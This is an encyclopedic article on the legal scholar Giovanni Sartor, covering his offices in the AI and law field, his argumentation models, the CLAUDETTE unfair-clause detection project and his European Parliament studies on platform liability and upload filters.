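# Giovanni Sartor's role in the AI and law community and his influence on European AI law

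## The field of AI and law and Sartor's offices and research in it, from 1987

Giovanni Sartor is an Italian legal scholar and a professor at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute (EUI), a postgraduate and research institution in Florence. Since the 1980s he has worked in AI and law, a research field that builds computer models of legal reasoning, applies AI to legal tasks and studies how law should treat AI. He became co-editor of the field's main journal in 1995 and was later president of its international society. He also designed models of legal argument, usually with co-authors, that other researchers took up. People in Brussels are more likely to know his name from the studies of platforms, data protection and AI that he wrote for the European Parliament. The influence of those studies on EU law is harder to establish than his importance in his own field, and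 has to be judged separately.

### How the field got its institutions

Researchers were writing programs about law well before they had their own place to publish. Thorne McCarty reported on TAXMAN, an early experiment in AI and legal reasoning, in the *Harvard Law Review* in 1976. Ten years later, Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues turned the British Nationality Act into a logic program, a set of if-then rules that a computer can use to work out who is a citizen. They published it in a general computing journal.

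Trevor Bench-Capon describes how the community then organised itself in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, his introduction to an anniversary issue of the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. The International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL) first met in Boston in 1987 and every other year after that. JURIX, an annual conference on legal knowledge and information systems, began in 1988 as a venue for Dutch research groups and later became international. Neither conference had room for long, finished articles, so Don Berman and Carole Hafner, who had done much to start ICAIL, founded the journal, which published its first four issues in 1992.

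By then the field also had a society, the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law (IAAIL). Bench-Capon dates it to 1991, but IAAIL gives 1987 on its home page, the year of the first conference. The later date fits better with the association's list of past committees, which starts in 1992.

Berman and Hafner wanted the journal to cover computational models of law, uses of AI in legal work, and the effects of such systems on lawyers and society. They did not list how governments should regulate AI in general. That has since become a topic in the field, but a minor one. The JURIX call for papers for 2026 has one line on the technical regulation of AI in a very long list of topics, and IAAIL's *ICAIL 2026* (2025) asks every author to explain how the paper relates to legal information, reasoning or processes. So a person can be eminent in AI and law without any special authority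 on how to regulate a social network. Sartor has worked on both AI and law and the regulation of technology. Besides his books on logic and legal reasoning, he published one on Italy's data protection code in 2003.

### Career and offices

Sartor took a law degree at Bologna in 1983 and a doctorate at the EUI in 1987, with a thesis on representing knowledge in legal applications of AI. According to his University of Bologna CV, *Giovanni Sartor*, he then spent two years as an official at the Court of Justice of the European Communities in Luxembourg, and worked from 1990 to 1996 at the legal documentation institute of Italy's National Research Council. He held the chair of jurisprudence at Queen's University Belfast from 1996 to 1999 before moving to Bologna. From 2006 he also ran a project at the EUI under a Marie Curie chair, an EU-funded post. A short biography from Católica Law in Lisbon,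 *Giovanni Sartor*, also lists his EUI professorship in legal informatics and legal theory and a large European research grant for the CompuLaw project (2019–2024).

Sartor's longest-held office is his editorship of *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. Berman and Hafner brought him in as a third editor in 1995, and by 2022 he was the longest-serving of the four people running it.

Sartor rose more slowly in the association. IAAIL's *Past Executive Committees* lists him as an ordinary member from 1996 to 1999 and again from 2004 to 2007, as vice-president in 2008–2009 and as president in 2010–2011. His CV instead lists him as a committee member continuously since 1995 and as president from 2009. The association's list is the better authority because it names the whole committee for each term, and Sartor is not on the committees for 2000 to 2003. As president, he gave an address titled "The law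 in AI & law" in Pittsburgh in 2011.

He also helped run conferences. IAAIL's *Past ICAILs* lists him as programme chair in Edinburgh in 2003 and as conference chair in Bologna in 2005. Zeleznikow and Sartor's *Proceedings of the 9th International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law* (2003) contains the Edinburgh papers. dblp's *International Conference on Legal Knowledge and Information Systems (JURIX)*, a computer science bibliography page for the other conference series, credits him as co-editor of the 2008 proceedings from Florence. It also lists him and Monica Palmirani as co-editors of the papers from the first JURIX doctoral consortium, a session for PhD students, held in Bologna in 2013.

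Jobs like these give people power over what a small field reads. Under the rules for ICAIL 2026, the programme chair alone decides which papers are accepted, and authors cannot dispute the decision. If the same rule applied in 2003, Sartor, as programme chair, chose that year's papers. A journal editor has similar power and holds it for much longer.

The presidency is weaker evidence of standing than it sounds. Seventeen people held it between 1992 and 2025, and every vice-president on the association's list later became president, so the real choice came two years earlier, with the vice-presidency. The offices show that colleagues trusted him to judge their work and keep things running, but not that anyone adopted his ideas, still less a legislator. IAAIL's *About us* does not list him on the present committee, though it does list Giuseppe Contissa, from his department in Bologna.

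### Rules that compete, and arguments about which rule wins

Sartor's scientific reputation rests on his work on how lawyers reason with legal rules that contradict one another, a problem every lawyer knows. In classical logic, a contradiction makes reasoning useless because any conclusion follows from it.

Sartor's 1992 article on conflicts between norms, in the journal's first volume, was one of several proposals to resolve such conflicts by finding consistent subsets of the rules and ranking them. Henry Prakken, a Dutch researcher on legal argument, considered it one of the best of these proposals but incomplete. He objected that people build an argument step by step and that it can fail at an intermediate step, so a model has to compare arguments as people construct them. By 1995 the two were writing together, and over the next two years they published a system based on arguments.

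Its building block is the defeasible rule, a rule whose conclusion holds unless a stronger rule or an exception defeats it. In symbols:

r: L₁ ∧ … ∧ Lⱼ ∧ ~Lₖ ∧ … ∧ ~Lₘ ⇒ L

Here r is the rule's name and L is its conclusion. Anyone relying on the rule must establish the plain conditions, L₁ to Lⱼ. The conditions marked ~ are assumptions, which the speaker may make until someone proves the contrary. An argument is a chain of such rules, each taking its plain conditions from the conclusions of earlier ones. An opponent can attack an argument by proving the contrary of one of its assumptions, which succeeds however the rules are ranked. The opponent can also argue for the opposite conclusion, in which case the ranking matters.

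A small example shows how this works (the statutes are invented). A journalist asks a public hospital for a former minister's medical file. Three rules apply:

- Rule *a*, from an act of 2005 on medical records: if a document is a patient's file, the hospital may not release it.
- Rule *b*, from an act of 2015 on open government: if a public body holds a document and someone requests it, the body must release it.
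- Rule *c*, a general principle: if two acts conflict, the later one prevails.

Prakken and Sartor test a claim through a dialogue between a proponent and an opponent. The journalist, as proponent, argues from *b* that the hospital must release the file. The hospital answers with *a*. Neither rule yet outranks the other, so the two arguments block each other. The journalist then argues from *c* that *b* outranks *a* because the open government act is ten years newer. The hospital's reply no longer blocks the journalist's argument, and the hospital has no moves left. An argument is justified when the proponent can leave the opponent without a move, whatever the opponent tries, so the journalist wins.

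Many older systems can't take the dispute further, because the programmer fixes the ranking of rules in advance. Prakken and Sartor made the ranking itself a conclusion that parties can argue for and attack. Suppose the hospital's lawyer finds a further principle, *d*, that a special rule prevails over a general one. Medical files are a special kind of document, so *d* ranks *a* above *b*, the reverse of the ranking under *c*. Neither side can now justify its claim without another rule, *e*, to settle the conflict between *c* and *d*, for instance that specificity counts for more than recency. With *e*, the hospital can open with *a* and answer every counterargument the journalist makes.

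In this game, the proponent has to remove doubt about the matter, much as a party with the burden of proof must in court, while the opponent only has to keep it in doubt.

The model captures well how lawyers argue about which principle of priority governs a case. It accounts less well for where the rules come from, or whether a given document counts as "a patient's file". Floris Bex raises a related limit in *Thirty Years of Artificial Intelligence and Law*, the anniversary review by Sartor, Araszkiewicz and colleagues. He writes that work of this kind concentrated on generic inference and left out the patterns of argument specific to law. Bart Verheij and others later modelled those patterns with argumentation schemes, which are templates for typical arguments, each with a list of critical questions.

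### Precedents and the values behind them

Courts also reason from earlier cases, often without rules to apply. Earlier programs described a precedent by its factors, meaning facts that favour one side or the other, and looked for the past case that shared the most factors with the new one. This method doesn't help when the precedents support both sides. Berman and Hafner proposed in 1993 that a program should also record the purpose each factor serves. Sartor and Bench-Capon developed this idea into a full model, published in November 2003 in a special issue on AI and law (*Artificial Intelligence*, volume 150, as listed in dblp).

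The standard test cases concern hunters who sue someone for spoiling their catch. In an old English case a man kept a decoy pond on his own land and caught ducks for a living, and a neighbour fired guns to scare them off. The pond owner won, although he had not yet caught the ducks in question. Two factors favoured him: he was earning his living, which serves the value of productive work, and he was on his own land, which serves the security of property. One factor favoured the neighbour. The ducks were still free, and a rule that nobody owns an animal before catching it serves legal certainty by preventing endless quarrels. Since the pond owner won, the model infers an order:

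{productive work, security of property} > {legal certainty}

The order can then guide a later case with quite different facts, provided they touch the same values. But a single decision gives little evidence of the order. In another case, a fisherman in the open sea had almost closed his net round a shoal when a rival slipped in and took the fish. Like the pond owner in the duck case, the fisherman was earning a living, but he did not own the sea. The duck case does not settle whether productive work outranks certainty by itself or whether the pond owner needed his land as well. In the model, each party therefore constructs a theory, a set of rules and value preferences that explains the precedents and favours its own side. The better theory explains more of the precedents with less contrivance. The fisherman lost in court. One theory takes this to mean that certainty outranks productive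 work alone, while another is that the rival was earning a living too.

A fair objection to this model is that the researcher, not the court, decides which value each factor serves. The model also leaves out the way precedents age, since a judgment that once showed a clear preference may carry little weight after the courts have changed their minds in other cases.

### What the field makes of this work

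For the journal's thirtieth volume, in 2022, the editors collected thirty commentaries on its past articles. At least three discuss articles by Sartor: the 1992 paper on conflicting norms, a 1998 paper with Prakken on arguing from precedents, and a 2006 paper on the logical structure of basic legal concepts. The 2003 model appeared in a different journal and has no commentary of its own, but Sartor and colleagues cite it as an example of "a substantial body of research" on how social values decide cases. They trace the idea to Berman and Hafner.

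All of this praise comes from people close to Sartor. He was an editor of the journal and first author of the article on its second decade, and board members chose the papers they wanted to write about. Bench-Capon calls the selection "the personal choices of a group of individuals". *A history of AI and Law in 50 papers* (Bench-Capon, Araszkiewicz and colleagues, 2012) is somewhat more independent. It discusses fifty papers selected from the first thirteen ICAILs, including Sartor's on a simple computational model of adversarial legal reasoning, and he is not among its two dozen authors. Even so, Prakken and Bench-Capon are among them, and the history appeared in the journal Sartor co-edits. In a field this size, it would be hard to find a competent judge who had never worked with him. ICAIL 2026, in Singapore, drew a little over 250 people, according to its host, the SMU Centre for Digital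 Law (*21st International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law (ICAIL 2026)*).

Sartor still publishes at the field's main conferences. dblp's *Giovanni Sartor* listed 51 journal articles and 112 conference papers by 2025. The University of Bologna's *Giovanni Sartor* lists four papers from ICAIL 2025 in Chicago and one from JURIX 2025 in Turin, and the university's *Results* adds two from ICAIL 2026 and one from a workshop held alongside it. JURIX 2026 does not open until 8 December, in Toulouse.

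Two of these papers, both with Prakken, use competing arguments to analyse causation, or whose act brought about a harm. Several others concern large language models, including whether they are worth using to find unfair clauses in online contracts. The workshop paper applies a "hybrid AI pipeline" to Italy's citizenship law, forty years after Sergot and Kowalski expressed Britain's in pure logic.

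### How the EU makes law, and what would count as influence

None of this work is legally binding, and a professor's idea must pass through three institutions to become EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, drafts the proposal and, with few exceptions, is the only body that may do so. The directly elected European Parliament and the Council, made up of national ministers, each amend the draft. Both must then adopt the same text, which their negotiators usually settle in closed meetings with the Commission. Parliament can also pass a resolution asking the Commission to propose a law, but the Commission may decline.

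Most of Parliament's detailed work happens in committees, where one member, the rapporteur, drafts the committee's report and its amendments. Members are rarely specialists and have small staffs, so committees and panels commission studies from outside experts. These studies do not state Parliament's position. Sartor wrote for the committee on the internal market and consumers (IMCO), the committee on legal affairs (JURI) and the panel on science and technology (STOA). They may well have asked him because of his standing in AI and law, but a commission proves only that someone wanted his views.

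The best evidence that a study went further is a public official document that cites it or acknowledges drawing on it. A committee report that credits a particular amendment to the study is much stronger evidence than a footnote in a background paper, which shows only that an official had the study to hand.

Mere agreement between a study and a later law is much weaker evidence of influence. By the time a bill on platforms or AI reaches a vote, consumer groups, companies, national regulators and other academics have all sent in advice, and much of it overlaps. A committee may also choose an expert because it already likes his views, in which case the study and the amendment would agree even if the study persuaded no one. Agreement is stronger evidence if the idea was unusual, the study proposed it first, and the law repeats it in detail.

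A study published after the Commission's proposal cannot have shaped that proposal, though it may have shaped the amendments. A study published after adoption can affect only how authorities apply the law or how legislators later revise it.

A regulation's failure to mention Sartor proves little about whether he influenced it, because legislators do not cite academics in regulations. Any trace of his influence is more likely to be in related documents, such as committee reports, Parliament's resolutions and the impact assessments that the Commission publishes with its proposals.

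## Teaching, students and collaborators in Florence and Bologna, from 2000

Sartor has built up a research group in Bologna and Florence. He and some of its members, including Francesca Lagioia, worked together on consumer contracts and data protection, mostly through CLAUDETTE, a program that searches for unfair clauses in the contracts people accept online. They later wrote studies for the European Parliament together.

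### Courses and summer schools

In Bologna, Sartor directed the doctorate in computers and law from 2000 to 2007 and again from 2012. He also ran a master's programme in legal informatics and the law of new technologies from 2000 to 2007 and again from 2010. His undated University of Bologna CV lists both jobs as current. The university lists him as a substitute board member of the doctorate in Law, Science and Technology for 2020–21.

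His EUI chair came with ONE-LEX, a project on putting European laws into a form that computers can execute. From 2008 to 2010 he also coordinated the EUI's LLM, a master's degree in law. According to his EUI staff page, the institute appointed him part-time professor in 2006 and has renewed his contract until 2026. It is unclear whether he will stay on after that. An undated page of the EUI's Centre for a Digital Society lists him as an adviser, and he was on the timetables of two EUI summer schools in July 2026.

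The older of the two, on law and logic, began in 2012. The EUI hosts it with Harvard Law School, and according to the University of Hamburg's *Summer School on Law and Logic* it is for students, lawyers, judges and scholars. The draft timetable in the EUI's *Law and Logic Summer School 2026* (2026) covers six days. Students start with propositional logic, which joins whole statements with "and", "or" and "if", then learn predicate logic, which can also express claims about all tenants or some contracts. They practise writing legal rules in both.

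Sartor teaches his main sessions on the fourth day, when students have learned enough logic to see its limits. He covers argument schemes, then how to formalise arguments, burdens of proof and presumptions. He and Prakken worked on similar topics in the 1990s. The next day he and Rūta Liepiņa introduce deontic logic, the logic of duties and permissions. Other teachers cover reasoning from precedents.

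The second school, on AI and law, is more practical. The European University Institute's *AI and Law Summer School 2026* (2026) offers hands-on sessions in rule-based systems, models of argument, machine learning and the analysis of court decisions. Prakken teaches the logical models of argument, and Sartor and Liepiņa teach fairness, explainability and the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems. Giuseppe Contissa teaches rule-based systems, and Lagioia teaches the analysis of contracts and privacy policies.

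Both schools give certificates of attendance and can help students enter the field, though a week is too short to train a researcher. Lagioia's *Curriculum Vitae* (2023) shows that she attended the logic school in 2013, as she was starting her doctorate, and worked as its academic assistant in 2017.

### Students, staff and co-authors

For most of the younger members of this group, there is no evidence that Sartor supervised their doctorates. The EUI's record of Przemysław Pałka's thesis, *Virtual property* (2017), does name Sartor as supervisor. The thesis is about the things people "own" inside online games and platforms, which the provider can alter or delete at will, and it ends by proposing a law to protect users. Pałka now works at the Jagiellonian University in Kraków.

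Sartor may well have supervised Liepiņa too. He is listed first on the examining board of her *Reasoning about causes and evidence in law* (2020), and the two had published together on causation since 2015. But the EUI's record doesn't identify a supervisor, and a second EUI professor sat on the board. Liepiņa later spent three years as a research fellow in Bologna and is now an associate professor in Latvia, according to the Riga Graduate School of Law's *Rūta Liepiņa*.

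Deirdre Curtin, not Sartor, supervised Marco Almada's EUI thesis, *Delegating the law of artificial intelligence* (2024). Almada has written with Sartor on AI and competition, and is now a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Luxembourg.

Lagioia worked as a researcher on Sartor's projects and later became his colleague. She received her doctorate in Bologna in 2016, and her CV doesn't name a supervisor. That year she worked at the EUI on two projects he was responsible for, one on the liability of autonomous systems and one on air traffic, and several more followed. The University of Bologna's *Francesca Lagioia* now lists her as an associate professor there and a part-time professor at the EUI.

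Contissa's career is similar. According to the University of Bologna's *Giuseppe Contissa*, he took his doctorate there in 2006, while Sartor was directing the programme in computers and law, and was a researcher at the EUI from 2011 to 2016. He too is now an associate professor in Bologna. His page doesn't list a thesis supervisor either, so Sartor may have directed the programme without supervising him.

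Federico Galli and Agnieszka Jabłonowska are among Sartor's co-authors. Galli edited the digital law textbook *Il diritto digitale* with Sartor, Palmirani and one other person. Jabłonowska has worked with Sartor on checking insurance contracts by computer. *LLMs for Unfairness Detection in Consumer Contracts* (Lippi 2024) lists her in the law faculty at Leiden.

Sartor also depended on established scholars with skills he didn't have. Hans-Wolfgang Micklitz, an EUI professor, brought consumer law to CLAUDETTE, and the computer scientists Marco Lippi and Paolo Torroni brought machine learning.

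### Air accidents and computable law

Many of these people worked on two large projects. ALIAS, which ran from 2010 to 2012 with a sequel from 2013 to 2016, dealt with liability for automation in air traffic. If a warning system tells a pilot to climb, a controller tells the same pilot to descend, and two aircraft collide, then the pilot, the controller, their employers and the maker of the system might each be liable. The more the machine decides, the harder it is to blame the person who followed it. The *Curriculum vitae* of Filippo Valente, a former member of the EUI team, describes the aim as rethinking European law to deal with such accidents.

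The EUI team worked with Deep Blue, a company in Rome. EUROCONTROL, the European air navigation organisation, paid for the follow-up. Through this work, the group dealt early with the question of who is liable when a person and a machine share a decision, which later came up for AI generally.

The European Research Council funded CompuLaw, which had the broader aim of making legal norms usable by computers and AI agents. Data protection statutes are written for people, so a program that handles personal data can follow one only if someone first puts its rules and exceptions into a form the program can apply. Defeasible rules like those in Prakken and Sartor's model are one such form. The project was due to end in 2024, but a Stanford conference biography gives its end date as 2025.

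Sartor also led LAILA and ADELE, two projects that used machine learning to predict court decisions. This was a big change from his work in the 1990s, when researchers wrote every rule by hand.

### How CLAUDETTE finds a suspicious clause

Under the EU's 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, a term that the parties did not negotiate individually is unfair if, contrary to good faith, it causes a significant imbalance in their rights and duties to the consumer's detriment. Consumers rarely sue over such terms, so the directive also lets consumer bodies challenge terms drawn up for general use. These bodies are short of staff, yet they have to choose the contracts, search them for suspicious clauses, assess each clause and prepare the case. In *CLAUDETTE*, Lippi, Pałka and colleagues (2018) set out to automate only the search.

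They began with fifty contracts from services such as Facebook, Netflix and Uber. Lawyers marked eight kinds of clause and gave each one a grade:

| Subject of the clause | Clearly fair | Potentially unfair | Clearly unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which court hears disputes | Courts where the consumer lives | (not used) | Courts in another city or country |
| Which law applies | Law of the consumer's country | Any other law | (not used) |
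| Limits on the provider's liability | Provider accepts the liability it cannot exclude | Limits for broad kinds of loss, such as lost data | Limits for physical injury, intentional harm or gross negligence |
| Provider ends the service | (not used) | For stated reasons | At any time, for any reason or without notice |

The lawyers graded clauses on removing users' content much as they graded clauses on ending a service. They always treated clauses as potentially unfair if they let the provider change the terms on its own or bound people merely for using a service. Clauses of the eighth kind require arbitration, a private procedure in place of a court. The lawyers graded these as clearly unfair if the arbitration took place abroad or rested on the arbitrator's discretion instead of law.

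Of the 12,011 sentences in the fifty contracts, 1,032 (8.6%) had a potentially or clearly unfair clause. The share ranged from 3.3% for Microsoft to 16.2% for TrueCaller, a caller identification app.

A classifier then has to learn from these labels which wording is suspicious. The program turns each sentence into a long list of numbers, x, which records its words, pairs of neighbouring words and parts of speech, and gives rare items more weight than common ones. A support vector machine, a standard statistical classifier, learns a weight for each item on the list (together, w) and a constant, b. It flags a sentence if

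w · x + b > 0

and training adjusts w and b so that this is true of the labelled sentences and false of the others, as far as possible. Lippi and colleagues trained eight of these classifiers, one for each kind of clause, and flagged a sentence if any of them did. The most telling phrases included "sole discretion", "any time" and "we may". The program has no notion of good faith or imbalance. It has learned how lawyers for online companies write when they reserve a right.

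To test the program, the researchers held back one contract at a time and trained it on the others. They measured precision (P), the share of flagged sentences that the lawyers had also labelled, and recall (R), the share of the lawyers' labelled sentences that the program found. They combined the two in a score, F1 = 2PR/(P + R), which is high only when P and R are both high. The eight classifiers reached a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.78. A vote among five systems did slightly better, with a precision of 0.83, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.81, compared with an F1 of 0.13 for random guessing. Neural networks did worse, possibly because there was too little text to train them on.

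An average contract in this set has about 240 sentences, 21 of them labelled. At these rates the voting system would find 16 or 17 of the 21 and wrongly flag three or four others. That would save a senior lawyer a lot of reading, but anyone who read only the flagged sentences would miss about four of the labelled ones.

### A flag is not a ruling

These scores measure agreement with the project's own lawyers. No court had ruled on most of the clauses, which is why Lippi and colleagues wrote "potentially unfair". The EU's Court of Justice had already decided whether some kinds were unfair, such as clauses that require disputes to be heard in a court far from the consumer. For other kinds, a consumer body would have to argue in court that the clause was unfair, and might lose.

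Fairness can also depend on things outside the sentence. A right for either side to end a contract may be harmless in one service but unfair in another, where the user would lose purchased apps or an email address. Dropbox's terms sent all disputes to courts in San Francisco, which the lawyers graded clearly unfair. The next sentence made an exception for people in places such as the EU whose law lets them sue at home, which the lawyers graded clearly fair. A program that classifies each sentence separately will flag the first without accounting for the second, which fixes the problem. The researchers knew this and planned to add context.

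### What consumer organisations did with it

BEUC, the European federation of consumer organisations, took an early interest. In July 2018, weeks after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) began to apply, it released a study with the EUI researchers on the privacy policies of 14 online companies. *Claudette meets GDPR* (2018) assessed whether each policy gave complete information, used clear language and described lawful processing. According to Digital Watch's *Automating the Evaluation of Privacy Policies using Artificial Intelligence*, about a third of the clauses were potentially problematic or gave too little information, and 11% of the sentences were unclear.

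It isn't clear how much of this the program did. According to BEUC's *Research suggests privacy policies of leading online companies do not fully respect GDPR* (2018), the researchers analysed the policies and were using the analysis to train the program. The figures therefore seem to reflect lawyers' judgment more than the program's performance, and the report describes them as preliminary. BEUC explained in *Artificial intelligence meets GDPR* (2018) that it wanted to know how far companies complied and to support a tool that could help consumer groups and authorities. It then paid part of the cost of CLAUDETTE's second phase, in 2019 and 2020.

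BEUC was a partner in CLAUDETTE and a funder as well as a user, which shows that a consumer organisation thought the tool worth paying for. A court or an authority striking down a clause that CLAUDETTE had found would be much better evidence that the tool helps consumers.

### Larger data and language models

Sartor has led all four phases of CLAUDETTE with Micklitz. The latest began in 2024, with Nicolas Petit as a third leader, and concerns contracts in several languages. By then colleagues were also continuing the work without him, as Galassi, Lagioia and others did in *Unfair clause detection in terms of service across multiple languages* (2024).

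Sartor did take part in the group's main recent test. Large language models can attempt a task from written instructions, which might spare lawyers from labelling thousands of sentences. In *Is It Worth Using LLMs for Unfair Clause Detection*, Panarelli, Galassi and colleagues (2025) tested seven of these models on an enlarged dataset of 142 contracts and 37,895 sentences. The dataset includes a ninth kind of clause, which makes users accept the privacy policy along with the contract.

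The researchers gave the models the lawyers' definitions and tried three ways of asking. They put everything into one prompt, asked a separate yes-or-no question about each kind of clause, or first asked whether a sentence concerned the subject and only then whether it was unfair. The last method generally worked best, because the models tended to label sentences unfair even when they had nothing to do with any of the nine subjects.

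About 92% of the sentences are harmless, so a model can look accurate just by recognising those. Macro-F1 is a fairer measure because it averages the scores for all categories, weighting rare and common ones equally. The original type of CLAUDETTE classifier, retrained on the new data, scored 61. The best of the BERT models, which are smaller language models that the team had trained further on labelled contracts, scored 78. Of the prompted models, Qwen, with 32 billion parameters, scored highest at 72, and the best of the smaller ones scored 62. The BERT models took one or two milliseconds per clause, while the prompted models took a second or more.

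Panarelli and colleagues concluded that BERT models were still the better choice. They had deliberately tested mostly small models that consumer groups and public agencies could afford to run, and had compressed them to fit on two graphics cards. The result does not apply to the much stronger models of late 2026, and even in this test Qwen did far better than the small models. The paper, whose first author was a student, won the prize for best innovative application at ICAIL 2025.

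The enlarged dataset has a weakness that a better model won't fix. In five of the nine categories, including unilateral changes and the removal of content, the lawyers labelled every clause unfair, so a program only has to recognise a clause's subject to label it correctly. The researchers also merged "potentially" and "clearly" unfair into one label for this test, so a consumer body could not use even a perfect model to identify the clauses it could most safely challenge.

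Other work from 2025 uses language models to find vague wording in Italian privacy policies and to search large collections of legal documents. Pałka, Lagioia, Liepiņa, Lippi and Sartor also published an article called "Make privacy policies longer and appoint LLM readers", the reverse of the usual plea for shorter ones. In 2026 Galli, Contissa and two others used language models to extract obligations from the AI Act, according to the University of Bologna's *Contissa, Giuseppe*. (The Sartor among them is Galileo, not Giovanni.)

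Researchers outside the group have used both CLAUDETTE's data and its idea. The original labelling task is part of LexGLUE, a standard set of tests for legal language software, and *Text to Trust* (2025) uses the data to compare ways of training language models that need more or fewer resources. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026), which matches platforms' terms to the categories in an EU database of moderation decisions, cites CLAUDETTE as similar because both fit varied contract language into fixed legal categories.

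## Advice on platform liability and automated filtering, and what the Digital Services Act did with it, 2017 to 2022

In 2017, the eCommerce Directive of 2000, which predates Facebook and YouTube, still determined whether online services were liable for their users' unlawful acts, known as secondary liability. Its hosting exemption protected a service that stored users' content from this liability if the service did not know of the illegal content or removed it promptly once it did. Courts could still order a host to remove content, but governments could not impose a general duty to monitor what users posted.

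IMCO, the European Parliament's internal market committee, asked Sartor whether exempting hosts from liability still made sense when some were among the richest companies in the world. He thought it mostly did. In *Providers Liability*, Sartor (2017) advised the EU to keep the exemption, extend it to more services, and take it away from careless ones. He returned to the subject in two studies published in 2020, before the European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act (DSA) that December.

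### Why make a platform pay for its users' acts?

Holding platforms liable helps victims, because a person who is defamed or cheated online often can't identify the culprit, or finds that the culprit has no money, whereas the platform usually has some. Liability also gives the platform a motive to remove harmful material and to keep it from appearing. And it seems fair that a company should spend part of its profits on the damage its business makes possible. Sartor accepted these reasons provided the platform can influence what its users do, because otherwise liability prevents nothing and punishes a company that did nothing wrong.

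On the other hand, liability may force services to shrink or close, and their users then lose a place to speak, trade or learn. It may also make free services unworkable. Wikipedia, for example, is free to read and run by a non-profit foundation, so it couldn't raise prices to pay damages. Sartor admitted that these two arguments had weakened for the largest companies since 2000.

Sartor worried most about collateral censorship, where a platform that fears sanctions removes its users' lawful speech. A single post earns a large platform almost nothing. Suppose (the figures are invented) that a post brings in a tenth of a cent in advertising, and there is a one in 10,000 chance that a court will make the platform pay €1,000 over it. The expected loss is ten cents, a hundred times the gain, so the platform is better off deleting the post even though it is almost certainly lawful.

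Employers and publishers are also liable for other people's wrongs, but they don't respond by forbidding all work or printing nothing. Sartor explains that they profit from each piece of work, control it, and usually know enough to judge whether it is legal. A social network seldom knows whether a post about a stranger is true. The risk of excessive removal also varies with the content. Software can recognise a complete copy of a film, but in a defamation dispute the platform has to judge between two users despite its own interest in avoiding liability. Large companies can afford to take a doubtful case to court, where a win protects them in many similar cases, but small ones tend to give in to whoever complains.

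### Active hosts and careless hosts

By 2017 courts in several countries had held that the exemption covered only "passive" hosts, which excluded any platform that organised users' posts, linked them to advertisements or removed some of them. Sartor thought that Italy's version of the directive explained some of these rulings. Under Italian law a host lost the exemption only if it ignored an official order, so a victim's repeated complaints had no effect. Judges who found this unjust avoided the exemption by declaring that the platform wasn't a real host.

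Sartor objected that such a rule rewards platforms for doing nothing about abuse and misses the purpose of the exemption, which is to protect services that connect people. A search engine, for example, has to rank pages to be useful. He therefore wanted the exemption to cover active intermediaries, meaning services that organise, present or moderate users' content, as long as this activity serves their role of connecting users. They would also keep the exemption if they removed unlawful or offensive material in good faith, an idea he took from a 1996 American law. They would still be liable for their own wrongs, such as misleading users.

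In return, a platform would lose the exemption if it breached a duty of care and the breach helped the user to break the law. Whether a missing precaution counts as a breach would depend on four things:

- how likely and how serious the harm was without the precaution
- what technology was available
- whether the platform could afford it, given its business model
- how it would affect users' rights and interests

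A platform might have to stop people from reposting a film it had already removed, for example, but a network operator would not have to filter every copyrighted work that passed through its cables. Sartor wanted the strongest protection for services used for speech and stricter duties for those used for trade. He also wanted a host to keep its liability exemption while it was unclear whether the content was illegal.

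Sartor observed that platforms remove too much when the law is uncertain, yet a four-factor test that a court applies after the harm leaves the law uncertain. His answer was to specify the duties separately for each kind of activity, so that a platform that had fulfilled them would know it was safe from liability, but this leaves the hardest part, defining those duties, to the legislator.

### When not using AI becomes carelessness

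IMCO commissioned him again for a series of studies in preparation for the DSA. Sartor (2020), in *New aspects and challenges in consumer protection*, made twelve recommendations in April of that year. The first eight, (a) to (h), concern consumers' data and treatment by traders, and the other four concern platforms:

- (i) The limits on liability should cover active providers, whether people or algorithms organise and moderate the content.
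- (j) A provider should lose this protection if it fails to take reasonable precautions, and doing without the best AI tools for the job may count as such a failure.
- (k) The EU should encourage the use of AI to detect unlawful content, in combination with human judgment.
- (l) It should also encourage outside firms to offer moderation, and companies to share software and training data, so that small platforms can use them too.

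Recommendation (j) is the boldest of these, and its wording is stricter than the reasoning behind it. Taken literally, it would put at risk any platform that had bought the second-best filter. In the body of the study, Sartor described only a duty of best efforts that takes account of the state of the art and the company's size and resources. He also wanted a person to make the final decision to block content, unless software was accurate enough for that kind of case.

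Five months later, Sartor proposed narrowing the duty further in a study for JURI, the legal affairs committee, which had asked about "upload filters", programs that check content as users post it. *The impact of algorithms for online content filtering or moderation* (Sartor and Loreggia, 2020) proposed that a platform should lose its protection only if it omits precautions that are "minimally necessary". Andrea Loreggia worked on the study under Sartor's supervision, and much of it explains what filters can and cannot do.

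### How filters work and why they make mistakes

The simpler filters look for copies of known files. A program can turn any file into a hash, a short code that in practice belongs to that file alone, and compare it with a list of hashes of banned files. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube shared a list of more than 200,000 hashes from terrorist videos. But cutting one second from a song changes its hash completely, so this method misses altered copies. A fingerprint records features of the content itself, such as the frequencies in a song or the movement of objects in a video, so it can still match after someone changes the format or the colours.

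Neither method helps with a new insult or threat. To detect these, a platform needs a classifier trained on labelled examples, as CLAUDETTE was. Such a classifier finds patterns that usually go with the label and may miss what makes a particular case different. Sartor and Loreggia compare two failures that involved similar images. YouTube removed thousands of videos of atrocities in Syria that might have served as evidence of war crimes, while several platforms failed to block a terrorist's live broadcast of his attack on mosques in Christchurch. Copy detection also makes mistakes, as when a musician who uploaded ten hours of white noise received five copyright claims.

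The labels are another source of error. No physical fact determines whether a joke is hateful, so a classifier reproduces the opinions of the people who labelled its training examples, including their prejudices.

Even a filter that is usually right can do a lot of damage when unlawful posts are rare. As an illustration, take a million posts of which 1% are unlawful, and a filter that is right 95% of the time on both kinds:

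| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlawful posts | 9,500 | 500 | 10,000 |
| Lawful posts | 49,500 | 940,500 | 990,000 |

The filter flags 59,000 posts, and only 16% of them are unlawful. If the platform blocks every flagged post, it blocks about five lawful posts for each unlawful one. For even half of the flagged posts to be unlawful, the filter would have to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of lawful posts while still catching 9,500 unlawful ones. A platform can set its filter to flag fewer posts, but then more unlawful posts get through.

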